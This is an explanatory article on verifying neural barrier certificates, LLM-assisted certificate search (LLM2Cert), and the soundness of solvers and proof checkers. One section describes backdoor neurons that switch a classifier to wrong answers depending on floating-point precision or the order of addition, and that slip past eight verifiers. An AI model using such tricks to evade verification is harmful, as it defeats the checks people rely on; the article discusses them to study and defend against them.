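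The rate Ḃ has to be strictly positive on the boundary. For example, suppose a system with one variable starts at x = −1, follows ẋ = 1, and must never reach x = 1. This system is unsafe because x does reach 1. The function B(x) = −x³ is positive at −1 and negative at 1, and its rate, −3x², is 0 at the boundary point x = 0. If the condition only required Ḃ ≥ 0 on the boundary, this B would falsely prove the system safe.

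Another common version of the condition allows B to fall while it is positive, as long as Ḃ(x) + αB(x) ≥ 0 for some constant α > 0. B then shrinks no faster than e^(−αt), so a trajectory that starts with B above 0 never reaches 0. Engineers often use this version when the system has a control input u, such as a motor force. A control barrier function requires that in every state with B ≥ 0, some permitted u satisfies the inequality. One can instead fix a controller, substitute its output for u, and check an ordinary barrier certificate for the combined system.

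### How a neural network learns a barrier

A neural network can represent B, with the state as its input and one number as its output. Training starts from randomly sampled states and a loss, a number that measures how badly the network violates the conditions on those samples. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use penalties that, slightly simplified, look like this for a small margin m:

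- max(0, m − B(x)) for a sampled safe state
- max(0, m + B(x)) for a sampled unsafe state
- max(0, −Ḃ(x) − αB(x)) for a sampled safe state, where Ḃ uses the best available control input.

With m = 0.1, an unsafe state with B = 0.3 has a penalty of 0.4, and one with B = −0.5 has none. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a weighted sum of the average penalties. Vertovec and colleagues first train the network to separate safe from unsafe states, then add the third penalty and gradually increase its weight in the sum. They add an extra penalty for the unsafe samples where B is highest.

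The third penalty applies throughout the safe set, which makes it easier to train with than a condition that applies only where B = 0. The set of states with B = 0 changes whenever the weights change, and a random sample almost never lands exactly on it.

A loss of zero does not prove that the network meets the required conditions between the sampled states, so a checker has to examine the trained network. Each counterexample it finds is added to the training set, and training resumes. FOSSIL, a tool that Abate, Ahmed and others released in 2021, automates this loop for barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, calls the result a neural proof. It consists of a rule giving sufficient conditions for the property and a network that an SMT solver has shown to meet them for all states.

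As with programs, a violation of the initial or unsafe condition gives a labelled state. A violation of the boundary condition gives an unlabelled state where B = 0 and Ḃ ≤ 0. Retraining the network can repair this violation by moving the boundary to either side of the state or by changing the slope of B there.

Unlike the decision-tree learner, a network may fail to fit its sample, because gradient-based training can get stuck. The earlier guarantees that the search ends therefore don't apply. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which FOSSIL needed one round of training and checking for several systems, but an average of 17 for a linear system with eight variables, where it succeeded from only eight of ten random starting points.

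### What the different checkers prove

The checker has to prove that inequalities hold for infinitely many real-valued states. Four methods are common, and they differ in which functions they accept and in what a failed check means.

| Checker | Works for | If it can't prove the condition | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact SMT solver | polynomials | returns a real counterexample or runs out of time | number of variables, size of the formula |
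| dReal | also sines, exponentials and similar functions, on bounded ranges | usually "delta-satisfiable", which is inconclusive | number of variables, size of the network |
| Sum-of-squares program | polynomials | inconclusive | number of variables, degree of B |
| Linear bound propagation | networks with most common activation functions | returns a counterexample or splits the region | number of regions |

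**SMT over the reals.** Complete decision procedures exist for polynomials over the real numbers, though not over the integers, and Z3 contains one. Its running time grows very quickly with the number of variables. An exact solver may not support equations that contain functions such as sines. dReal, an SMT solver for such functions, returns one of two results. "Unsatisfiable" proves the obligation, as with other SMT solvers. "Delta-satisfiable" means only that a slightly weakened query has a solution, where the user sets the size δ of the weakening.

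Suppose the query is x² + 0.0005 ≤ 0, which no real number x satisfies. With δ = 0.001, the weakened query is x² + 0.0005 ≤ 0.001, which x = 0 satisfies, so dReal may answer "delta-satisfiable" although the obligation is true. The same answer would be correct if the obligation were false, so it neither proves nor refutes the candidate.

A smaller δ resolves this example because the obligation holds with a margin, but it doesn't help when a condition only just holds. A Lyapunov function, which proves stability, is 0 at the equilibrium and positive around it, so its value falls below any fixed δ near that point. Many tools avoid this by leaving out a small disc around the equilibrium.

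The sum-of-squares method relies on the fact that a polynomial is never negative if it is a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2x + 3 equals (x − 1)² + 2. An optimisation program can search for such a decomposition and for the coefficients of B at the same time, so proposing and checking become one calculation. The method works only for polynomial B and f, and someone has to choose which powers of the variables B may contain. It is also incomplete, because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares. In Kranzlmüller and colleagues' tests on linear systems, PRoTECT, a tool of this kind, took 0.8 seconds with four variables, 7.7 seconds with six and 68 seconds with eight.

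**Linear bound propagation** encloses each nonlinear activation function in the network between two straight lines. One common activation function, ReLU, turns negative inputs into 0 and leaves others unchanged. If a ReLU neuron's input y lies between −1 and 1, its output lies between the lines 0 and (y + 1)/2. Passing these bounds from layer to layer produces two linear functions of the state that bound the network's output from below and above over a region of states.

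A barrier check also needs bounds on Ḃ, which multiplies the slopes of B by the components of f. Vertovec and colleagues extend the method to the slopes and handle products with McCormick relaxation. If a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀,

whose right-hand side is linear in a and b. They replace f by its linear approximation plus a guaranteed bound on the error. If f itself contains a neural network, bound propagation can enclose that network too.

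The procedure divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. On each simplex, it checks a linear lower bound for Ḃ + αB. A linear function takes its smallest value at a corner, so if the bound is non-negative at all the corners, the condition holds throughout the simplex. If the upper bound shows that the condition fails somewhere, the checker has a counterexample. Otherwise the bounds are too loose, and the procedure cuts the simplex in two across its longest edge and repeats the check on each half. Most of the cutting happens where B or the condition is close to zero.

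Vertovec and colleagues tested the method on six networks, using a computer with a modest graphics card, and it verified all of them. It took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on two networks that each had two layers of 64 neurons, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. dReal timed out on two others, including one with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons that bound propagation verified in 145 seconds. The slowest case took 36 minutes and involved about three million regions. These calculations use rounded numbers, which is a separate source of error.

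**Exact checks for ReLU networks.** A network with only ReLU activations is made of flat pieces, and the derivative in the usual boundary condition doesn't exist at the creases where they meet. Some earlier methods assign ReLU a derivative there anyway. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) criticise this as not rigorous.

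On each flat piece, B(x) = w · x + b for some fixed w and b. Under Ren and colleagues' own condition, the set B ≥ 0 is invariant if and only if, in every piece that contains a full-sized part of the set's boundary, w · f(x) ≥ 0 at every point of that boundary. The inequality need not be strict here because they assume that f is regular enough to give unique trajectories and that B is positive everywhere inside the set.

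The algorithm finds the relevant pieces by repeatedly halving the segment between one initial state and one unsafe state until it locates the boundary. It then moves from piece to neighbouring piece along the boundary, which must be connected. An earlier exact method also had to examine the places where pieces meet. If n pieces share a point, that can require checking 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, whereas the new condition needs at most one check per piece.

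Ren and colleagues proved or refuted the certificate in each of their 24 test cases. In two dimensions, a network with two layers of 64 neurons took under four minutes. In six dimensions, two layers of 8 neurons took about six minutes, and two layers of 12 took more than eight hours. Exact checking is therefore practical only for small networks or few variables.

### A certificate worked by hand

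One of the systems in the LLM2Cert study has two variables and two control inputs:

ẋ₁ = x₂ + u₀
ẋ₂ = −(3/10)x₁ − (1/5)(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − (1/10)x₁³ + u₁

It starts anywhere in the disc of radius 3/5 around the origin and must avoid the disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). Each control input must stay between −1 and 1. The language model proposed

B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²).

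The invariant is therefore the disc of radius 1 around the origin. There are four things to check.

1. **Control limits.** Since 2|x| ≤ 1 + x² for every real x, both inputs stay between −1/2 and 1/2.
2. **Initial condition.** In the initial disc, x₁² + x₂² ≤ 9/25, so B ≥ 16/25.
3. **Unsafe condition.** The point (2, 2) is about 2.83 from the origin, so every unsafe state is at least 1.82 away from it. Hence B is below −2.3.
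4. **Boundary condition.** Here x₁² + x₂² = 1, and the rate is Ḃ = −2x₁ẋ₁ − 2x₂ẋ₂.

Substituting the equations and collecting terms gives

Ḃ = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + q·x₁x₂ + (2/5)(1 + cos x₁)x₂², with q = −7/5 + x₁²/5.

On the boundary both squares are at most 1, so each denominator is at most 2. The first two terms are therefore at least x₁² and x₂², and together at least 1. The last term is never negative, because a cosine is never below −1. That leaves q·x₁x₂. The size of q is at most 7/5, and the size of x₁x₂ is at most (x₁² + x₂²)/2 = 1/2, so this term is at least −7/10. Altogether,

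Ḃ ≥ 1 − 7/10 = 3/10 > 0.

This completes the proof that the system is safe. The bound is conservative, since the smallest value of Ḃ on the circle is about 0.83. The controller is essential because without it the first two terms disappear, and B would fall near (0.95, 0.3).

The automated check of the same certificate took several attempts. SMT solvers proved the first three items, but none proved the boundary condition. Z3 and Yices don't support the cosine. dReal needs a finite range for each variable, and the problem allowed the whole plane, although x₁² + x₂² = 1 keeps both variables between −1 and 1. cvc5 reached its 30-second limit. LLM2Cert then prompted the language model for a proof in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step. The model's first proof cited a lemma by an incomplete name, and its second applied a lemma in the wrong form. Lean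 accepted the third, which uses the bounds of −1 and 1.

### LLM2Cert on 105 systems

Asking a language model for barrier certificates goes back to BarrierBench, a set of 100 safety problems that Taheri and colleagues published in 2025. Their method gave the model counterexamples from SMT solvers. LLM2Cert, from October 2026, adds Lean as a second checker and a broader test set. Of its 105 systems, 80 come from the literature, 11 are harder versions of published systems, and 14 are new ones with five to ten variables. For 54 of the systems, the task is to prove safety. For the rest, it is either to find an invariant set that avoids the unsafe states or to prove stability.

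Cao and colleagues kept only 32 BarrierBench problems when choosing the 80. In many of the rest, the controller cancels the difficult terms, or the extra variables do not affect the others. The selection includes none of BarrierBench's nine problems with five or more variables.

LLM2Cert works as follows:

1. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposes a certificate and, where needed, a controller.
2. The program evaluates the conditions on a few thousand sampled states, and rejects the candidate if any of them fails. Passing this test counts for nothing in the proof.
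3. Each remaining obligation goes to SMT solvers or directly to Lean, and any genuine counterexample goes back to the model.
4. If the solvers time out or answer "delta-satisfiable", the model tries to prove the same statement in Lean. It may write only the proof and can't change the statement, leave gaps or add axioms.

For each system, the model can propose up to five candidates and has 40 minutes. Cao and colleagues proved in Lean that the conditions imply safety or stability, so that part of the argument doesn't rely on a textbook proof.

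| Set-up | From the literature (80) | Harder versions (11) | New (14) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guess, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| SMT only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Full LLM2Cert | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

One guess did better than five guesses with a single checker, probably because the single guesses had both checkers available. Cao and colleagues counted the successful runs that had needed no feedback instead of running the one-guess set-up separately. On that reading, feedback added 18 systems and having both checkers instead of one added more than 20, so the choice of checker mattered at least as much as the chance to try again.

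A second experiment confirms this by keeping the 81 successful certificates fixed and changing only the checker. On the 41 systems with polynomial equations, SMT solvers verified every certificate, in under two seconds on average, and Lean verified 30. On the other 40, the solvers verified 18 and Lean verified 34, though Lean took more than ten minutes on average. Raising the solvers' time limit from 30 seconds to 15 minutes per obligation let them verify only one more certificate, 59 instead of 58.

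Precise feedback helped the model with Lean proofs, as it did with loop invariants. Cao and colleagues collected 26 obligations on which the first proof had failed. Given only the fact that its proof was wrong, the model repaired one. It repaired 17 when given the raw error messages, and 21 when the errors were sorted and suitable lemmas suggested.

For safety alone, LLM2Cert succeeded on 45 of the 54 systems. It had 24 failures in total, few of which were clear refutations. In six, the model produced no usable candidate in time. The other 18 ended during the search for a Lean proof, mostly because time ran out, so many of those certificates may be valid.

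### Relaxed and exact conditions

A tool can make its task easier by proving a slightly different statement. It may leave out a small region around an equilibrium, replace a sine with a polynomial approximation, or accept "delta-satisfiable" as good enough. For instance, a Lyapunov function that meets its conditions everywhere except in a disc of radius 0.01 around the equilibrium can't prove that the system settles there, because it doesn't constrain the behaviour inside the disc.

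Cao and colleagues measured how often this matters by running five earlier tools on the 51 systems that at least one of them could handle. The tools verified 19 systems by their own standards, but only 11 of those certificates were accepted under the exact conditions. Of the other eight, four had ended in "delta-satisfiable" and four, all from a sum-of-squares tool, failed a stricter recheck. These outcomes are inconclusive, so the eight certificates may still be correct, but they don't prove the stated property.

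LLM2Cert verified 40 of the same 51 systems under the exact conditions. The older tools produced certificates for two of the systems it missed, which suggests that neural proposers still find some certificates that a language model does not. The bound-propagation method of Vertovec and colleagues did best in the recheck. It verified only four of the eight systems it could handle, but the recheck accepted all four certificates.

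FOSSIL's success depended very much on the test set. It verified 8 of 49 systems here, and 5 of the 8 certificates passed the recheck. It succeeded in most runs on the 13 systems that Kranzlmüller and colleagues chose.

### Larger systems

Kranzlmüller and colleagues remove the separate checking stage by building the proof into the loss. They train on whole sets of states instead of samples. The method passes the initial set through the network and computes a range guaranteed to contain every value of B on that set, and does the same for the unsafe set. For the boundary, it repeatedly splits the state space, discards the parts where B can't be 0, and computes a range containing all possible values of Ḃ on the rest. The loss is positive as long as any of these ranges extends to the wrong side of zero. When the loss reaches zero, all three conditions hold for all states, and training ends with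 a proof. The soundness of the result then depends on the code that computes the ranges.

The method succeeded on all 13 test systems, which had two to nine variables, from each of ten random starting points. Average times ranged from half a second to 19 seconds. On the linear system with eight variables, it took 1 second, compared with 48 for FOSSIL. On a two-variable system with an exponential in its equations, it took 19 seconds, compared with 0.1 for FOSSIL. The perfect success rate depends on choosing a suitable network for each system. On the exponential system, the simplest network never succeeded, and the best configuration in a separate comparison of network shapes succeeded in nine runs out of ten.

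Nine variables is still few for a power grid or a road network. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, handle far larger systems when those systems are monotone. A system that moves in discrete steps is monotone if larger values now never lead to smaller values later. Road traffic is typical, since more cars on one stretch never mean fewer cars further on. Suppose also that increasing the values in an unsafe state never makes it safe. Alavi and colleagues prove that such a system is safe if and only if it has a barrier certificate that never rises as the values grow.

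Checking therefore takes much less computation. Let c be the top corner of a box of states, where every variable has its largest value. Every state in the box lies below c, so its successor lies below the successor of c. If B is still non-negative after one step from c under the largest possible disturbance, it is non-negative after one step from every state in the box. One simulator run is therefore enough to check the whole box, and the checker doesn't need the equations. Under mild assumptions about how the boxes divide the space, the number of simulator runs grows only linearly with the number of variables.

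Alavi and colleagues designed a neural network that is monotone by construction and trained it to meet these conditions. They certified a traffic network with 1,000 variables and an oscillator network with 13,659, in tests where competing methods failed to converge or ran out of memory. The user has to know from the physics that the system is monotone, because a limited number of simulator runs can't establish it. A system that is not monotone can be embedded in a monotone system with more variables.

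## When is a checker's acceptance not a proof?

The method's guarantee rests on the assumption that the checker never accepts a false claim. Real checkers are programs, and they can violate this assumption by accident. Some reason correctly about exact real numbers, while the system itself calculates with rounded ones. Others contain bugs, or rely on a solver that does. (Tools that count a "delta-satisfiable" answer as a success also accept unproved claims, but their designers chose to do so.)

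### How rounding breaks a true statement

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, keeps 24 digits, and double precision keeps 53. Single precision can therefore represent 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2 but not 2²⁴ + 1, which the computer rounds to 2²⁴. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate two consequences:

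- The result depends on the precision. 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.
- The result depends on the order. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1.

Errors of this size can make a property that is provable for real numbers false in the program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function in some neural networks that maps x to x/(|x| + 1). For real numbers, a larger x never gives a smaller result. In single precision, x = 15 gives 0.9375, but x = 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. The result falls because the computer, when it adds 1, rounds the denominator from 16.00000286 up to 16.00000381, since single-precision numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it. A checker that reasons about real numbers would correctly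 accept "SoftSign never decreases", but the program would violate it.

A checker that calculates in floating point also has to control its own rounding. The standard way is interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper bound for every quantity and rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so that the bounds always enclose the exact result. Szász and colleagues call such a checker theoretically sound. They prove that this doesn't guarantee practical soundness, which requires the checker to also cover every result that the running network can produce.

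The proof needs only addition. Take the sum 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ in double precision. From left to right, every intermediate result is exact, so interval arithmetic returns an interval containing only the true value, 2. If the computer instead adds the numbers in the order 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 − 2⁵³, it loses each 1 to rounding and gets 0, which lies outside the interval. The order in which a network adds its numbers depends on the software library, the processor and the number of inputs processed at once, and it can change from one run to the next.

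Szász and colleagues built backdoors out of such sums. They added a neuron to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The neuron detects the precision or order of addition and can switch the network to wrong answers. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another, running on a graphics card, classified 98.11% correctly when it processed them in batches of ten and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

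Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers on these networks. All eight found the easiest backdoor, but all missed the one that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on the order of operations. The verifiers' claims about the exact network were still true, and ordinary networks don't contain these backdoor neurons. The hardest backdoor also stayed inactive in all eight environments they tried. But a user who downloads a network from a stranger has no assurance that a verifier's verdict applies to the copy that runs. A verifier could give that assurance if it followed the precise rounding and order of operations of a deterministic installation, but the researchers don't offer a general way to do this.

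### False certificates of robustness

A classifier is robust at an input if every other input within some distance ε gets the same class. A quick test for this uses an upper limit L, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the winning class's lead over another class can change as the input moves. If the lead over every other class is greater than L·ε, no input within distance ε gets a different class.

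Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that very small weights could make an existing program for this test certify outputs that are not robust. Their example is a network with two weights, w and −w, where w is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. For an input x it outputs wx and −wx, so the class changes at x = 0. The correct constant is L = 2w. The program computed L = 0, probably because it squares the weights to calculate L, and single precision rounds a number as small as 10⁻⁷⁶ to zero. With L = 0, the test no longer depends on ε, and the program certified every output as robust at every distance.

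The same program also had an ordinary bug. To avoid dividing by zero, it added 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector used as a divisor, which gives too small an L when the vector is very short. Tobler and colleagues took a digit classifier that nobody had trained for robustness, and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The program then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58. They found a nearby input with a different class for 8,682 of the certified images.

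A replacement checker, written in Dafny, calculates with exact fractions, and its code has been proved correct. This removes rounding from the checker's own calculation, but the proof still assumes that the network calculates exactly too. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for false certificates from this checker and found some for all three image networks tested. They occurred only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. At the usual distances, such as 0.3, the search found none for ordinary test images.

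It did find some after Murray tampered with the weights. The change adds a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two almost cancel. But near one million, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 1/16 apart, so the rounding errors become much larger and remain after the subtraction. The altered digit network still classified 98.33% of the images correctly, and the verified program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 as robust. At least 24 of those certificates were false. There were at least 204 false certificates for a network that classifies clothing and at least 370 for one that classifies small photographs.

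A larger L can't repair this, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray keeps the L of the exact network and bounds the rounding separately. Let m be the computed lead at the input x. The lead that the computer would calculate at any other input within ε is then at least

m − E₀ − L·ε − E₁.

The exact lead at x is smaller than the computed one by at most E₀. Moving to the other input reduces the lead by at most L·ε, and rounding there reduces it by at most E₁. If the computed lead minus these three terms is positive for every other class, the floating-point network is robust at x. The error bounds assume a particular precision and standard rounding. They hold for any order of addition, although the machine-checked version of the theory covers only one order.

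The new test rejected every certificate that Murray knew to be false. On five of six networks, the share of inputs it certified was at most about six percentage points lower than with the exact-arithmetic test. But on the photograph network, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, or to 33.0% with extra measurements in double precision. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the 2,000-line Python program that runs the test has no such proof.

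One could instead verify the network's actual code, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight established software verifiers on 912 small tasks. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks and a wrong one on 3%, so roughly one in five definite verdicts was wrong.

### Why a wrong "unsatisfiable" goes unnoticed

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how a competition scores verifiers when the organisers often don't know the right answers. Verifiers gain 10 points for a correct verdict and lose 150 for a wrong one. If one tool reports that a property holds and another reports a violation, the second has to produce a valid counterexample. This test is unreliable for counterexamples very close to the boundary, which may be valid under one implementation of floating-point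 arithmetic and invalid under another.

A tool that reports a violation is expected to prove it, because it has evidence to show. An SMT solver's answer of "satisfiable" likewise comes with values that anyone can substitute into the formula, but *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) points out that an answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with nothing to inspect.

A wrong "unsatisfiable" answer makes the checker accept a proof obligation that doesn't hold, and once all three obligations have passed, the search stops without rechecking the candidate. A wrong "satisfiable" answer can only mislead the proposer.

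Researchers find such errors by giving solvers problems with known answers. *Once4All* (2025) reports 43 confirmed bugs in three SMT solvers. Most were crashes, but four were soundness bugs, and three of the bugs in Z3 had gone unnoticed for over six years. *SoundnessBench* (2024) uses neural networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. It revealed bugs in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, which later won the 2026 competition.

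*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes a test of commercial tools that compare two versions of a hardware design. The test generates complicated designs that are equivalent to trivial ones by construction. When a tool wrongly reports a difference, its counterexample often contains the wrong value it computed for the complicated design. To turn this missed proof into a false one, the testers ask the tool to prove that the design produces that value, and the tool often reports success.

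Philipp, of the German security company secunet, found five solvers that wrongly answered "unsatisfiable" on some problems. One problem Z3 got wrong was to find a set B that contains 0, has only members from 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four members in its union with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} is a solution, but Z3 in its default settings answered that there is none. Boolector and Bitwuzla, two solvers for fixed-width numbers, resolved a name to the wrong variable when a formula redefined that name. The logic-programming solver clasp reported no solutions for a program that had two, and reported a solution to another program as optimal although a better one existed.

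Philipp reported defects to the maintainers of Z3, clasp and several other tools on 18 November 2026. Within three days, the clasp team had fixed both of its reported defects and the Z3 team had fixed two of its three.

### A valid proof of the wrong problem

The fifth solver, which *Sundance* (2026) introduced for program verification, supplies a proof with its answer. Its input is a script, which can add a condition and later withdraw it. Philipp found that the solver ignored the withdrawals. Given a script that requires x = 1, withdraws that condition and then requires x = 2, the solver answered "unsatisfiable" and gave a valid proof that x can't be both 1 and 2. The right answer was "satisfiable", because x = 2 was the only condition left.

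This matters for invariants because checkers often put several queries into one script. Suppose such a script tests the candidate "x ≠ 700" for the counter, which starts at 3. The first query checks whether x can be both 3 and 700, and the solver correctly returns "unsatisfiable". The script then withdraws these conditions and checks whether a step can lead from a state other than 700 to 700. A step from 693 does, so the correct answer is "satisfiable". A solver that still includes x = 3 and x = 700 would return "unsatisfiable" again, with a proof that is valid for the conditions it kept, and the checker would accept a candidate that isn't inductive.

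### Proof certificates

If a solver records its reasoning as a proof certificate, a much smaller program can check the record, and nobody has to trust the solver. For Boolean formulas, the LRAT format makes this check very simple. The formula has to be a list of clauses, all of which must be true. Philipp gives an example with four:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No values of x and y satisfy all four. The certificate shows this in two steps, each of which adds a clause and names the earlier clauses that justify it:

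5. **x**, from 1 and 2. Assume that x is false. Clause 1 then makes y true, and clause 2 is false. So x must be true.
6. **The empty clause**, from 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 makes y true, and clause 4 is false.

The empty clause has no literals, so no assignment can make it true, and deriving it proves the formula unsatisfiable. The solver may have searched for hours to find the steps, but the checker only follows the hints in the order given. An older format, DRAT, leaves out the hints, so its checker has to search for the right clauses.

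Even such simple programs can be wrong. Philipp found that lrat-check, a widely used LRAT checker, accepts the empty clause with no hints. It therefore accepts a refutation of the clauses "x or y" and "not x or y", which are both true whenever y is. Another checker, drat-trim, reads a number with a leading zero as octal. When a formula writes variable 10 as 010, drat-trim treats it as variable 8 and finds a contradiction that isn't there.

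The checker itself can be proved correct because it does so little. Philipp had AI agents write two LRAT checkers, with machine-checked proofs that they accept a certificate only if the formula is unsatisfiable. One comes from the proof assistant Isabelle. The other is faster and written in Rust, and the agents proved it correct with Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. On 65 large certificates, the longest 4.6 gigabytes, the Rust checker was as fast on a single thread as the fastest unverified checker.

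The proof has to cover the program's output too. In an early version, the agents had proved the decision correct but not the code that reports it. Someone could swap two lines so that the program printed "verified" after every rejection, and Verus would still accept it. Verus now also confirms that the program can't reach the function that prints "verified" until a check succeeds.

### Certificates for SMT answers

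Certificates for SMT answers need more kinds of step than LRAT has. Philipp's agents extended Z3 to write them:

- Boolean steps work as in LRAT.
- Theory steps justify facts about numbers or functions. For example, if a = b, then p(a) and p(b) are either both true or both false.
- Definition steps rewrite a term in an equivalent form or introduce a name for it.

Z3 supplies a multiplier for each linear inequality. Suppose a query requires x ≥ 2, y ≥ 2x and y ≤ 3. With the multipliers 2, 1 and 1, the inequalities become 2x ≥ 4, y − 2x ≥ 0 and −y ≥ −3. Their sum is 0 ≥ 1, which is false. The checker only has to multiply and add, because Z3 has already found the multipliers.

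If Z3 can't justify a step, it marks a hole in the certificate, and a hole always fails the check. The checker traces back from the empty clause to find the steps used to derive it, and only those have to pass. It also reads the script itself to confirm that every assumption among them is a condition that was still in force when the script made the query. A proof like Sundance's would fail because it depends on a condition that the script had withdrawn.

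Two checkers, one from Isabelle and one in Rust, must again both accept. For queries about fixed-width numbers, a verified program instead translates each query into Boolean clauses, a SAT solver refutes the clauses, and a verified LRAT checker checks the refutation.

The correctness proof for the Rust checkers seems circular, because it was done in Verus, which relies on Z3. Philipp therefore used the checkers to certify every answer Z3 gave during that proof. The Isabelle checkers don't depend on Verus, so a bug in Verus alone can't make both the Rust and Isabelle checkers accept a false certificate.

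*Whiel* (2026) applies the same principle without a new checker. The platform first searches for an invariant, then has a theorem prover prove the resulting obligations again in a form that Lean's small kernel can check. If this step fails, the platform issues no certificate.

### Checking the translation

A certificate shows that a query is unsatisfiable, but not that it was the right query. Verus translates a Rust program in several stages. The last intermediate form, AIR, is a small language of statements and assertions, and Verus turns each piece of AIR into a query for Z3.

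One could try to prove this translator correct once and for all. Philipp uses translation validation instead, which checks each translation separately:

1. The validator reads the AIR code and computes the formula that has to be valid for the assertions to hold. A theorem in Isabelle establishes that if this formula is valid, no assertion can fail.
2. It compares the formula with the query that Verus sent to Z3, ignoring differences in names.
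3. It writes out the text it has just compared, and the certificate must refute exactly that text.

The third step matters because two programs can read the same text differently. Four of six independent reviews of the validator's rules found serious errors, although the agents' own tests had all passed each time. One reviewer invented a symbol name that the validator and the certificate checker split differently, and the system then reported a false query as both validated and certified. The two programs now use the same rules for splitting text, and they agreed on two million test inputs designed to make them disagree.

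### Coverage and cost

Philipp tested the system on 20 Rust programs, which produced 3,726 queries. Every query passed both certification and validation. The two SMT checkers accepted 3,710, and the Boolean route handled the other 16, which involved fixed-width numbers.

| Program | Queries | Time for Verus | Time to certify and validate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker for logic-program certificates | 1,944 | 75 s | 545 s |
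| Checker for SMT certificates | 1,394 | 1,291 s | 743 s |
| LRAT checker | 195 | 18 s | 32 s |
| 17 example programs | 193 | 21 s | 26 s |
| All 20 | 3,726 | 1,405 s | 1,345 s |

Overall, checking took about as long as the original verification, but it took seven times as long for the largest program and a little over half as long for the second largest. These times come from a laptop that was also doing other work.

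The perfect coverage doesn't show how well the system would work on other people's code. The 20 programs are the three checkers and 17 of Philipp's own small examples, and the agents designed the certificate format to cover what these programs need. The checkers reject queries about text strings, for example. On the standard library that comes with Verus, which isn't included in the 3,726 queries, the system certified 95.9% of the proof obligations.

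### Does this only move trust?

Z3, the other solvers, the last translation step and all the certificates have left the trusted base, as have the AI agents' own tests and reports. Philipp lists what remains:

| Still trusted | Size or role |
|---|---|
| Specifications of what the checkers must prove | 2,546 lines in Isabelle and 2,538 in a matching Verus version |
| Parsers and the programs around them | about 7,300 lines |
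| Code that reads input and prints verdicts | 1,150 lines |
| Tools that stop the agents from changing specifications | 1,357 lines |
| The front end and standard library of Verus | translate Rust into AIR and supply basic lemmas |
| Isabelle's kernel and code generator, and the compilers | check the proofs and produce the programs that run |

Philipp also assumes that the hardware and operating system work correctly.

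The system moves trust from one set of programs to another, as Philipp concedes: "Zero trust moves trust; it does not remove it." The case for the system is that what must now be trusted is easier to examine. The agents wrote about 45,000 lines of Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust, and nobody has to read most of it. A person reviews some 5,000 lines of specifications, which define what it means for a formula to be unsatisfiable and change far less often than a solver does. Where two checkers exist, a wrong result would be accepted only if both made the same mistake.

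Nobody has read the parsers, and the one for fixed-width numbers has no second version to compare it with. In a review of that parser, 15 of 18 errors inserted on purpose passed the agents' tests, and three of them would have led to false proofs. One made the parser confuse "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents have since added 101 tests, which catch all 18. Nearly all the agents ran on the same language model, so two separately written parsers may well contain the same mistake.

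The largest gap is the front end of Verus. Philipp knows of three bugs in it that let an ordinary-looking program prove a false statement. In each case the front end produces a wrong query, Z3 correctly finds it unsatisfiable, and the system certifies and validates the result. For someone verifying their own Rust program, the certificates rule out errors in Z3 but not errors in the earlier stages of Verus.

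Solver bugs may also not be dangerous enough to justify so much work. Donaldson, who has spent years finding bugs in verification tools, is "not fully sold" on how much harm such bugs do. Philipp's results partly support his doubt, since none of the defects in SMT solvers affects the queries that Verus produces. Most involve unusual features or settings, and a bug does harm only if it hides a real fault in the system under test.

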